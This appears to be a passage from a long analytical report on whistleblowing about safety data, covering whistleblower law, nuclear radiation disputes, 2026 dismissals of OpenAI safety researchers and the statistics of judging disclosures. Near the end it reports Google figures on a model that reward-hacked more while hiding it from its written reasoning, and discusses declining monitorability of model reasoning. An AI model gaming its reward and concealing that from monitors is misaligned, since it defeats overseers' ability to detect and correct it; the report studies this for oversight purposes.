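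The EU's whistleblower directive protects reports of breaches of EU law but not reports of danger as such, which is its main weakness for safety data. Its definition of a breach is broad, however, and includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. The insider needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and falls within the directive's scope. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a badly wrong safety figure could suggest a breach even if nobody has been harmed yet.

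Unlike the American laws for private-sector staff, the directive sets out when a whistleblower may go public. They may do so if they have reported to the authorities and seen no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. They may also do so if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success. National rules on classified information still apply.

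### Proposals in the US Congress

Three federal proposals would add protection specifically for AI workers, and all three were still pending when Sayidali and colleagues compared them in August 2026. Senators introduced the oldest, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, on 15 May 2025, and it went to the committee on health, education, labor and pensions (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). The bill had three sponsors from each party (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). It would protect reports of substantial and specific danger even if no law had been broken. In June 2026 two of the sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but also covered contractors. The third proposal, a broad bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower provisions, which Sayidali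 and colleagues praise with more reservations.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want the bills to penalise companies that impose silencing agreements, protect unpaid outside testers, and state that taking back equity counts as retaliation. They also find that the original bill may leave out evaluators working under contract and employees who report violations of state AI law. The state-law gap is serious because there is little federal AI law to violate.

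The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), whistleblower groups backed the bill but said that Congress must never accept such an override in exchange for the bill's protections. Under that trade, an AI worker in California could gain the right to report dangers below SB 53's threshold, but might lose the state rules that make a misleading safety statement unlawful.

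Wider AI legislation made little progress in the autumn of 2026. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on 29 September that it was unclear whether senators would introduce a joint safety bill before the election. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills. Attaching a proposal to the defence bill is more promising because Congress passes one every year, although negotiators often drop amendments. Any proposal that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

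### A failure rate five times the published one

Suppose a company's system card gives a model's failure rate on a safety test as 0.4%. A tester inside the company runs the same test 2,000 times and records 40 failures, or 2%. At the published rate, the tester would expect about 8 failures, give or take 3, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The company measured its figure honestly and has broken no law. The tester tells a regulator and, a month later, a reporter.

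For the nuclear rules and the federal employee law, the table uses hypothetical cases in which the same gap between figures occurs at a power plant, a weapons site or a government laboratory.

| Law or proposal | Telling the regulator | Then telling a reporter |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Protected if a safety employee reasonably fears a catastrophe above the threshold, or if any employee reasonably suspects an unlawful statement; contractors have no protection | Not protected |
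| New York's section 740 | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific, usually after telling the employer; includes contractors | Not protected |
| EU directive | Protected if the tester reasonably believes there was a breach of EU law | Protected if the regulator takes no appropriate action in time, or in an emergency |
| Federal AI proposals | Would be protected if the danger is substantial and specific; contractors clearly included in the defence amendment | Not protected |
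| Section 211, at a nuclear power plant | Protected if the figure suggests a possible violation of nuclear rules | Uncertain |
| Energy Department rule, at a contractor's weapons site | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific | Not protected |
| Whistleblower Protection Act, at a government laboratory | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific | Protected unless a statute forbids it or the data are classified |

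The failure rate alone doesn't determine the middle column, because the laws on danger depend on how much harm a failure does, not just how often the model fails. If the test measures whether the model gives usable instructions for a biological weapon, a 2% failure rate could support a report under any of the AI laws. If it measures bad medical advice, a thousand failures that each injured one patient would not meet SB 53's threshold, because they wouldn't be a single incident, but they could easily be a substantial and specific danger under New York law.

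The tester may still be protected if a court later finds that the company broke no law, because the tester needed only a reasonable belief, when reporting, that it had. A fivefold gap on the same test is good evidence that a statement was misleading, but much weaker evidence if the tester knew that the system card described an earlier version of the model. Checking the version before reporting therefore makes the figure more reliable and strengthens the tester's legal position.

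Talking to the reporter doesn't cancel protection for the earlier report, but it gives the company a separate reason to dismiss the tester. OpenAI cited the handling of sensitive information when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. In California the company would have to prove that it would have dismissed the tester for the leak alone, and a clear breach of a confidentiality agreement might be enough. The tester would have a stronger case if dated records showed that the retaliation began during the month before the reporter knew anything.

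Going through a legislature is sometimes a safer way to reach the public. Section 740 counts Congress and state legislatures as public bodies, so a New York tester could give the figure to a legislative committee, which can publish it. This is riskier in California, because SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority" without defining the term, and the institute warns that it may not include members of Congress.

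## How organisations respond, and what the response shows

A company that learns of a failure rate five times its published one can investigate the discrepancy or change the subject. These responses are easy to confuse because almost any official statement can sound like an answer. The recipient of a disclosure can usually tell them apart by checking whether the reply would help anyone recalculate the failure rate.

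### Kinds of reply

| Reply | Example | What the recipient can do next |
|---|---|---|
| New data | The AEC's corrected detection distance for the Rainier test | Compare the new records with the old claim |
| A named error | Facebook's note that its "one in three" slide covered only girls who already had body image issues | Check the original wording and redo the sum |
| An independent review | The five scientists who examined Knapp's milk paper | Ask who chose the reviewers and what they could read |
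| Delay | The objections that held up Marston's paper | Ask for a reason and a date |
| An appeal to authority | The claim that international experts had validated the French dose tables | Find out what the experts checked |
| An attack on motive | "Sour grapes" from a disgruntled employee | Look for records the insider doesn't control |
| A charge of procedural breach | "The employee mishandled confidential information" | Ask whether the breach changed the number |

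Of the seven replies, only the first three address the figure, and any of them can lack substance. A named error may be trivial, such as a wrong date for one explosion, and a review can take so long that it amounts to a delay.

An evasive reply is only weak evidence that the insider is right, because organisations also respond evasively to false accusations. Lawyers often advise them to say little, and privacy rules can limit what an employer says about former staff. Sometimes a full answer would reveal a real secret, as the gamma spectra that Penney asked Marston to remove would have done.

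### When the insider really did break a rule

Suppose that the tester who counted 40 failures in 2,000 runs had copied the logs to a personal laptop, and that the company dismissed the tester, saying truthfully that its policy forbids such copying. The failure rate would still be 2%, and anyone with access to the original logs could repeat the count.

Some rules protect the data. If the tester ignored an instruction to reset the model between runs, the count could be wrong. A technician who breaks the rules on labelling milk samples may measure milk from the wrong farm. If the figure would have been the same had the insider obeyed the rule, the charge of breaking it may justify a dismissal but has no bearing on the danger.

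A breach by an insider matters more when they offer only testimony, because readers then depend on their honesty. Even then, lying to an investigator damages their credibility far more than using a forbidden messaging app.

An employee who disclosed a safety measurement can be guilty of breaking the rule cited for their dismissal, even if that wasn't the real reason for it. The most useful evidence is how the organisation treated other people who broke the same rule. If a dozen employees sent documents to outside partners in the same way, and the company dismissed only the one whose measurement embarrassed it, the rule probably wasn't the reason.

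### Tamplin's correction of Sternglass

In 1963 the AEC asked John Gofman, a physician and nuclear chemist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, to set up a biomedical research division at its Livermore laboratory in California. The laboratory mainly designed nuclear weapons. Arthur Tamplin, a biophysicist in the division, led a small group that estimated how radioactive material would reach people.

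In 1969 Ernest Sternglass, a physicist at the University of Pittsburgh, claimed that fallout had killed about 400,000 American infants. Infant mortality in the United States had fallen quickly until about 1950 and more slowly afterwards. Sternglass extended the earlier trend and blamed fallout for the gap between that trend and the actual death rate. But anything that slowed the decline would have produced the same gap. For example, antibiotics may already have prevented most of the deaths they could.

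Tamplin estimated that the radiation itself had caused about 4,000 deaths, a hundredth of Sternglass's figure. The AEC welcomed the refutation but not the new estimate. In a 1994 Energy Department oral history, Gofman recalled that AEC officials had wanted Tamplin to publish the criticism of Sternglass alone and leave the estimate for a more specialised journal. Tamplin refused, Gofman backed him, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published Tamplin's article in December 1969.

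There was a reasonable case for separating the critique from the estimate. Tamplin could show that Sternglass's method was unsound without offering a rival figure, and his figure of 4,000 depended on the unproven assumption that even very small doses do some harm. But an article that only refuted the figure of 400,000 would have left many readers thinking that the true number was close to zero. Gofman was not a neutral witness and recalled the conversation 25 years later, so his account of what the officials wanted is weaker evidence than the article itself.

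### The estimate of cancer deaths

By the time the article appeared, Gofman and Tamplin had produced a much larger number. Federal guidance allowed the population an average dose of up to 0.17 rad a year, on top of natural and medical radiation. At an engineering conference in San Francisco on 29 October 1969, they estimated that if the average American received this maximum, it would eventually cause 16,000 extra cases of cancer and leukaemia every year.

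Their approach was to express the harm from each rad as a percentage increase in the normal cancer rate. A simplified version of the calculation assumes that people accumulate 30 years of exposure, that each rad raises the cancer rate by 1%, and that about 320,000 Americans die of cancer in a normal year, as they did at the time:

$$0.17\times 30\times 0.01\times 320{,}000\approx 16{,}000$$

In 1970 Gofman and Tamplin raised the estimate to 32,000 deaths a year, which corresponds to an increase of 2% per rad. They called on the government to cut the permitted dose at least tenfold.

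This insider disclosure was unusual because the data behind it were mostly public. Gofman and Tamplin relied on studies of the Japanese bomb survivors and of patients who had received radiation treatment. The estimate was awkward for the AEC mainly because its own scientists had made it. Critics could also check it easily by replacing any of the assumptions and seeing how the answer changed.

### The AEC's objections

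The most important scientific objection from the AEC and its supporters was that nobody was receiving anything close to the guide's ceiling of 0.17 rad a year from nuclear power. The average dose from reactors was a tiny fraction of that. At 1% of the guide, Gofman and Tamplin's own method would give 160 deaths a year, or 320 with the later figure.

The AEC was right about this, but Gofman and Tamplin had calculated the consequences of exposure at the limit, not at current levels. They could also reply that if the industry never needed to expose people to so much radiation, the government could lower the limit at little cost.

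Most of the evidence linking radiation to cancer came from people who had received large doses within a short time. Gofman and Tamplin assumed that the same dose spread over decades would do as much harm per rad, but many radiation biologists disagreed because they expected cells to repair some of the damage. Critics also doubted that radiation raised the rate of every kind of cancer by a similar percentage, because in 1969 the evidence was much stronger for leukaemia than for most other cancers.

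These objections addressed the figure, and a reader could recalculate the total with a lower risk per rad and without some types of cancer. But they did not show that 0.17 rad a year was safe.

### Tamplin's staff

Other responses did not address the arithmetic. During 1970 the laboratory took away most of Tamplin's staff of about a dozen. Gofman and Tamplin called this harassment, while the laboratory denied any reprisal and attributed the changes to budgets and priorities. Gofman also said that Chet Holifield, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, had threatened them in private. Gofman lost the AEC's support for his cancer research and left Livermore in 1973, and Tamplin later joined an environmental group.

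The timing supports Gofman and Tamplin, since the cuts came within a year of their testimony to Congress, but tight government research budgets in 1970 could also explain them. A fairer test would compare Tamplin's group with others in the same division. If the other groups lost a tenth of their staff while Tamplin lost nearly all of his, a general shortage of money would be a poor explanation.

Whatever the reason, the loss of staff hindered the research. Tamplin's group estimated doses to the public, which was the work needed to improve the disputed figure. The laboratory could have kept the group and asked another team to check its results.

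### The 1972 review

The government also asked the National Academy of Sciences for an independent review. The academy's committee on the biological effects of ionising radiation, known as BEIR, reported in November 1972. It estimated that an average dose of 0.17 rem a year would eventually cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths a year in the United States, most likely about 6,000. The committee also judged the existing guide unnecessarily high, because society could meet its needs with much lower exposures.

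Gofman and Tamplin's first estimate was therefore just above the top of BEIR's range, and their second was more than twice the top. The dispute was over how many people would die at the permitted dose. Even BEIR's lowest estimate was in the thousands, so no figure in the range supported an assurance that the dose was harmless.

Later evidence is kinder to Gofman and Tamplin. In 2006 another Academy review, BEIR VII, estimated about 570 cancer deaths for every 100,000 people who each receive 10 rads at a low dose rate, averaging men and women. The United States had about 205 million people in 1970. If each received 0.17 rad a year, the deaths from each year's exposure would come to

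$$205{,}000{,}000\times 0.17\times\frac{570}{100{,}000\times 10}\approx 20{,}000$$

This is between Gofman and Tamplin's two estimates and more than three times BEIR's most likely figure from 1972. The comparison is rough, because the 2006 risk applies to a longer-lived population and the true risk could easily be half or twice as large. Still, it would be wrong to call the 1969 estimate a wild exaggeration.

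Gofman and Tamplin were right that the limit allowed a substantial number of deaths and that radiation could cause many kinds of cancer. But actual exposures were far below the limit, as the AEC said, and the estimate did depend on assumptions nobody had yet tested at low doses. The AEC acted on part of the criticism in 1971, before the review came out, by proposing that power reactors be designed to keep the dose to the people living nearest to about 5 millirem a year, a hundredth of the limit for an individual.

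### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Their dispute with OpenAI has so far been about how they handled information, unlike Gofman and Tamplin's dispute with the AEC, which began over a number.

Korbak worked on monitorability, meaning how well people can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. He helped investigate why it had declined in OpenAI's Astra-class models and was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face inquiry. Balesni tested models for misalignment and had also worked on that inquiry. He was trying to get rival companies to agree not to build models that nobody could monitor. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

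OpenAI initially said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A week later, it cited a "thorough investigation" and "clear policies" and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) adds that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct and several violations by the three. OpenAI did not publicly specify the misconduct or violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack.

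### The researchers' accounts

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. Each also posted a statement on X.

Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, orally but not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, and the company was still developing its policies during it. This appears to conflict with OpenAI's reference to clear policies, although a company can have clear general rules on confidentiality without having specific rules for a new kind of inquiry.

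The letter gives the fullest explanation for Wang, whom OpenAI accused of accessing an executive's email. She had permission to use the account for recruiting and says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. The department didn't, and messages from both accounts kept appearing together in her inbox. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she reported it to the executive within minutes.

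Balesni had shared material with people outside OpenAI as part of his work with other companies. The letter says that he kept his managers informed, discussed the work with executives and board members, and removed sensitive details before sharing the material. Chan reports that Balesni thinks OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three call the stated reasons for their dismissal pretexts, which OpenAI denies.

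In the letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also respond to two rumours. One concerned an article in *The Information* on 1 September about a technique behind Astra that might make models harder to monitor. They deny being the source and say they don't know who was. They argue that they had no reason to leak, because the article undermined their negotiations with other companies. That is plausible, but motive alone can't establish who spoke to the reporter. The other rumour involved a shared memo written for the board. They say OpenAI never raised it with them, so they had no chance to respond.

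Most of the letter is about the people still at OpenAI. It warns that staff will become afraid to work with outsiders if they can't tell what is allowed, and asks the company to write down how they may do so. It also asks OpenAI to keep Sam Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that it remained committed to safety.

### The Signal messages

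Later in October the press reported a more specific explanation. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding that they had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, who had taken part in the Hugging Face inquiry. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) describes the three as researchers who fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders look at them.

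Disappearing messages can protect a sensitive investigation if someone loses a phone, but they can also hide a breach of confidentiality. Either way, they make the dispute harder to resolve, because the messages that could have shown who was right may no longer exist.

The three say that they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Whether this is true may depend on what counts as confidential. Even after Balesni had removed the details he considered sensitive, a document could still contain something that company policy classed as sensitive. Both sides could then believe they were telling the truth.

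Other records could narrow the disagreement. The policies in force on the relevant dates would show whether staff could have known the rules. Email logs and requests to the IT department should confirm or contradict Wang's account almost to the minute. It would also help to know how OpenAI treated the other researchers who spoke to METR, and whether any of them used disappearing messages. By the end of October, OpenAI had not published the investigation's findings, the messages at issue or the specific rules each person had allegedly broken.

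The existing evidence is not enough to establish whether OpenAI had good grounds. The company's public reply dealt with conduct and did not answer the researchers' main technical worry. The two sides partly agree on that worry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called the ability to monitor written reasoning "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". Even if all three researchers broke the confidentiality rules, the decline in that ability would still need attention.

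### Congress asks for details

On 29 October Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions, to be answered by 13 November. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The lawmakers described the researchers as "apparent whistleblowers" dismissed for sharing information with an outside group, which assumes part of what OpenAI disputes.

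The letter also makes an allegation that would be easier to connect to a safety measurement. Citing the *New York Times*, it says that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. OpenAI's August reply to Casar did not mention these warnings. Dated emails or meeting notes could show whether the employees gave the warnings and how the executives answered.

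On the day of the letter, OpenAI announced that it had run its new monitoring system on records of the attack, and that the system had flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. This reply includes data, which makes it much more useful than a statement about trust. But OpenAI's engineers already knew about the attack when they ran the test. Outsiders would need to know whether they had used those records to develop the system, and how often it raises false alarms during ordinary runs, since a monitor that flags every run would also have caught this one. If the result holds up, it lends some support to the two employees, because it suggests that better monitoring could have given OpenAI more than a day to intervene.

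### An earlier dismissal

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who led its product policy team and had objected to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February that the stated reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister called the allegation false, and OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the complaint or the investigation's findings. The merits of her objection to adult mode, which included doubts about whether the company could keep the content away from teenagers, don't depend on why she was dismissed.

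### How often disclosers suffer retaliation

Individual cases like these can't show how common retaliation is. Large surveys of staff give the best evidence, but they don't measure exactly what an insider wants to know.

The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects federal employees from unfair treatment, surveyed a sample of them in 2010 and published the findings on whistleblowing in *Blowing the Whistle* (2011). About 42,000 people responded, 58% of those invited. About a third of those who had reported wrongdoing and thought that others had identified them as the source said they had experienced reprisals or threats of reprisals. The proportion was about the same in 1992.

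*Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (2008) reports a lower rate. An Australian team led by A. J. Brown surveyed 7,663 staff at 118 government agencies. About 22% of those who had reported wrongdoing said that managers or colleagues had treated them badly as a result.

Studies that start with known whistleblowers find much higher rates of retaliation. *Whistle-Blower Disclosures and Management Retaliation* (Rothschild and Miethe, 1999) found that 69% of the whistleblowers it studied had lost their jobs or been forced to retire. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person was dismissed, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

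The different ways of finding people could account for most of this gap. Suppose that 1,000 employees report wrongdoing and their employers retaliate against 300. Half of the 300 leave, and everyone else stays. A survey of current staff would reach 850 of the original group, 150 of whom had suffered retaliation, and would give a rate of 18%. Now suppose that another researcher finds people through news stories and support groups, and reaches half of those who suffered retaliation but only 5% of the others. The result is

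$$\frac{150}{150+35}\approx 81\%$$

The true rate is 30% in both cases. Staff surveys miss people who have already lost their jobs, while studies of known whistleblowers miss those whose managers quietly fixed the problem.

Other biases are harder to correct. Nearly all the surveys record what people believe happened to them, and an employee may mistake an ordinary bad review for retaliation or never learn why a promotion fell through. People who expect retaliation often stay silent, so the rate among those who speak may understate the rate the others would have faced. The wording of a survey also matters. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American non-profit, found that 79% of US employees who reported misconduct in 2020 said they had suffered retaliation, up from 44% in 2017. Managers' behaviour is unlikely to have changed that much in three years, so differences in the questions or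 the sample probably explain some of the rise.

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 26 samples covering 18,781 people and found that those who reported outside the organisation tended to suffer more retaliation than those who reported internally. This doesn't prove that reporting outside causes more retaliation, because people often do so only after a conflict with their managers has begun.

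No comparable survey covers AI companies. An answer to the House Democrats' question about other dismissals could reveal more cases at OpenAI, but calculating a dismissal rate would also require knowing how many employees raised safety concerns and kept their jobs.

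## Judging whether a disclosure is credible

Most recipients can't repeat an insider's measurement, so they have to judge it from the record, the method, other sources and the organisation's answer. They can't tell whether the figure is right from how the organisation treated the insider.

### A procedure for the recipient

1. Authenticate the record. Ask for the original file instead of a retyped table, and look for details that only the programme could confirm. Genuine records contain mistakes too, so check for impossible values.
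2. Test the method. Recalculate the figure from the record, then change each assumption and see how far the answer moves.
3. Look for a source that doesn't share the first one's data. Two newspapers that quote the same spreadsheet count as one source.
4. Put the exact figure to the organisation. "Did 40 of 2,000 runs fail?" is harder to evade than "Do you have any comment on safety concerns?" Leave out anything that would identify the insider.
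5. State what remains unknown. A plain sentence such as "we have not seen the transcripts" tells readers how much to rely on the figure and tells other investigators what to look for.

Testimony, the lowest grade of AI evidence, contains nothing to recalculate, so judging its credibility depends almost entirely on the third and fourth steps.

### The person who brings the figure

An insider may be an expert on only part of what they disclose. A technician who has sampled milk for ten years is a good authority on a contamination reading, but perhaps not on how many cancers the contamination will cause. Access also matters, because someone who ran a test can answer questions that someone who only heard about it cannot.

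An insider with a motive to exaggerate, such as a grudge, is more likely to leave out safe readings than to invent dangerous ones, so the recipient should ask for every reading from the same period.

People who risk their careers to disclose a figure probably believe it, but a faulty instrument or a bad assumption can still make it wrong. Ernest Sternglass may have been sincere in blaming infant deaths on fallout, but his method was unsound.

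Evidence that an insider is sincere can add little to a disclosure's credibility. Suppose, for illustration, that insiders always speak up when the official account is wrong. When it is right, 2% of them make a false disclosure because they are lying and 10% because they misread the data. A disclosure is then about 8 times as likely when the account is wrong as when it is right (100% against 12%). Proving that the insider is honest eliminates the 2% but raises the ratio only to 10. Checking the insider's method could raise it much further.

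### How far a disclosure should move an opinion

Such ratios can be combined with what the recipient believed beforehand:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence if the account is wrong})}{P(\text{evidence if the account is right})}$$

Suppose an editor starts with a 10% probability that an official account is materially wrong, or odds of 1 to 9. The editor then receives a documented disclosure that would be ten times more likely if the account were wrong than if it were not. The odds become 10 to 9, a probability of 10/19, or about 53%. That is enough to justify an investigation but not a headline saying that officials misled the public.

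An outside laboratory then takes its own samples and gets the same result. If this result is 20 times more likely when the official account is wrong than when it is right, the odds that the account is wrong rise to 200 to 9, or about 96%.

Now suppose that the second report comes from another employee who used the same file. It shows that the first employee copied the numbers correctly, but any error in the file would affect both reports. A likelihood ratio of 1.2 might be fair, which would raise the probability only from 53% to 57%. An editor who mistook the second report for an independent one and multiplied the odds by ten again would reach 92%.

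The starting probability makes a large difference at first.

| Starting probability | After the disclosure | After the independent replication |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 67% |
| 5% | 34% | 91% |
| 10% | 53% | 96% |
| 30% | 81% | 99% |
| 50% | 91% | 99.5% |

Someone who trusts the organisation might start with a 1% probability that its account is wrong, and someone who doesn't might start with 30%. After the disclosure they are still far apart, at 9% and 81%, and neither is unreasonable. After the replication, both think the account is probably wrong. Time is usually better spent getting a replication than arguing about how trustworthy the organisation is.

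The ratios are guesses as well. An editor can estimate one by imagining 100 programmes whose official accounts are wrong and 100 whose accounts are right, and asking how many in each group would produce a disclosure this well documented. Answers of 50 and 5 give the ratio of ten. If the editor thinks 10 of the programmes with correct accounts would produce such a disclosure, rather than 5, the ratio falls to five and the 53% falls to 36%. De George's condition that the evidence should convince an impartial observer amounts to asking for a high ratio.

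A replication that finds no effect needs the same scrutiny. NIOSH, the American research institute for workplace health, looked for extra leukaemia deaths in a group of radiation workers. About 8.3 deaths were expected without the extra risk, and the accepted risk estimate implied only 0.6 more. By a standard 5% test, the study had about a 7% chance of finding a significant excess if the extra risk was real and a 4% chance if it wasn't. Not finding one multiplies the odds by 0.93/0.96, or about 0.97, which would lower the editor's 53% to 52%. NIOSH wrote that the study had "almost no statistical power" to detect such a risk.

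### What words and silence can convey

In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled how much a claim can convey when nobody can verify it. In their model, one person knows the facts, another has to act on them, and the two want somewhat different things. Suppose the danger is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and an insider wants the public to react as if it were 0.1 higher than it is. If the public believed exact figures, the insider would inflate them, so the public can't take them at face value.

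The insider can credibly convey only whether the danger is above or below 0.3. The public reacts to "low" as if the danger were 0.15 and to "high" as if it were 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. When the true danger is exactly 0.3, the insider wants a reaction of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. Below 0.3 the insider prefers "low" and above it "high", so the insider has no reason to lie. If the gap between what the insider and the public want reaches 0.25, the insider can't credibly convey anything. The same logic applies to an official who wants the public to worry less. In practice, people can lose their jobs or reputations for lying, so their statements are more credible than in the model, where lying has no penalty.

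Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that when a company's data are verifiable, readers can learn from its silence. Suppose several companies have failure rates between 0 and 10%, and everyone knows each company can prove its own rate. The company with the lowest rate publishes it. Readers then assume the silent companies are worse than average, so the next best company publishes to avoid suspicion. This continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by publishing, and readers can infer from its silence that its rate is the highest.

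The argument fails if companies have innocent reasons for secrecy, or if readers can't tell whether a company has the data. Suppose the editor again starts at 10%, and organisations withhold damaging data 90% of the time. If they withhold reassuring data only 5% of the time, silence has a likelihood ratio of 18 and raises the probability to 67%. But if privacy rules, trade secrets or weapon designs lead them to withhold reassuring data 40% of the time, the ratio is 2.25 and the probability rises only to 20%. A recipient can make silence more informative by asking for less, such as a count of failures instead of transcripts, because a company has fewer good reasons to refuse a smaller request.

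The threat of retaliation distorts which reports reach a recipient. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models an authority that relies on a potential whistleblower to decide where to intervene, and a suspect who can threaten to retaliate against the whistleblower if the authority intervenes. If the authority acts on every report and never acts without one, any intervention reveals to the suspect that the whistleblower reported. The threat then stops the reports, and their absence looks like evidence of good conduct.

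Their answer is to weaken the link between complaints and inspections. For instance, a nuclear regulator could inspect 80% of the plants where someone had complained and 20% of the others, so managers would know that an inspection might have nothing to do with a complaint. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014), the earlier version of the work, suggests getting people to complain first and only then increasing enforcement. A rise in complaints can therefore be good news. If California's first yearly report on AI employees' disclosures shows very few, that could mean the companies are safe or their staff are afraid.

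Having many accusers doesn't always make an accusation credible either. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a person in power who may wrong several people, each of whom can report it. When a conviction brings a severe punishment, potential accusers have a strong reason to coordinate, and their reports can become almost worthless as evidence. One remedy is to reduce the punishment. The model concerns people with separate experiences, so it fits several employees who each allege retaliation better than several who have read the same log.

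### Google's figures on Gemini 4 Argon

A claim is more believable when it hurts the person who makes it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a mistake in one of Google's own training runs. Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts to a high score, known as reward hacking, but accidentally applied the penalty to what the model wrote in its reasoning as well.

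Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model began with 100 hacks and the 26% rise applies to hacks themselves. It would have mentioned about 89 of the 100 at the start and about 80 of the 126 at the end. Someone who counted only the admissions would have reported a 10% improvement while hacking rose by about a quarter. This is only a rough reconstruction, because Google measured features that tend to accompany hacking. In Google's comparison run, where the grader couldn't see the model's reasoning, the talk of hacking stayed roughly constant,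 which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

Google had little reason to invent this result. But publishing it did the company less harm than it might seem, because the run was small and not part of any product. The result also supports Google's policy of not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. There is therefore good reason to believe the figures, but less reason to trust the rest of the report, including the claim in one heading that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research.

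Cheng also gives an example of a company staying silent for an innocent reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, turned out to be unusually good at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the test for it didn't exist yet.

### Pressure on Thomas Mancuso

Thomas Mancuso's case is a harder test of the procedure because both things were true: officials behaved badly, and his study had serious faults. In 1964 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) hired Mancuso, an epidemiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, to study the effects of low-level radiation on workers at several government nuclear sites. His best-known results came from Hanford, a plutonium plant in Washington State.

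Cold War Patriots' *Dr Thomas Mancuso an American Hero*, a tribute from a nuclear workers' group, quotes the epidemiologist Brian MacMahon as saying that much of the motivation for Mancuso's study was a "political" need for assurance. In 1974 Samuel Milham, a Washington state employee, found evidence that radiation was making nuclear workers ill. The AEC urged Mancuso to publish a rebuttal, and his contract officer, Sidney Marks, asked him to endorse a reassuring press release. Mancuso refused because some cancers take decades to develop and it was too early to say.

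Mancuso's refusal to offer reassurance counts in his favour. He could have supported that reassurance with real numbers, because his own early analyses had shown that workers who had died had received lower doses than those still alive.

The government ended Mancuso's contract in 1977 and gave the study to other contractors of the Department of Energy, which took over from the AEC's successor that year. The department called his work unsatisfactory, which Mancuso disputed. *Review of the Department of Energy's Controversial Termination of a Research Contract* (1979), by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that officials had long been unhappy with the study and had considered replacing Mancuso years before they knew of Milham's findings. Those findings therefore can't have been the original reason for replacing him. But GAO also warned of an image problem when an agency that promotes nuclear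 power has its own contractors study the safety of nuclear power. Marks had moved to one of those contractors and was now studying the same workers.

### The 1977 findings

Mancuso had brought in the statistician George Kneale and Alice Stewart, a British epidemiologist who had linked X-rays during pregnancy to childhood cancer. In November 1977 they published an analysis of 3,520 men who had worked at Hanford and died between 1944 and 1972. The 670 who died of cancer had received an average of 1.38 rads, compared with 0.99 for the rest.

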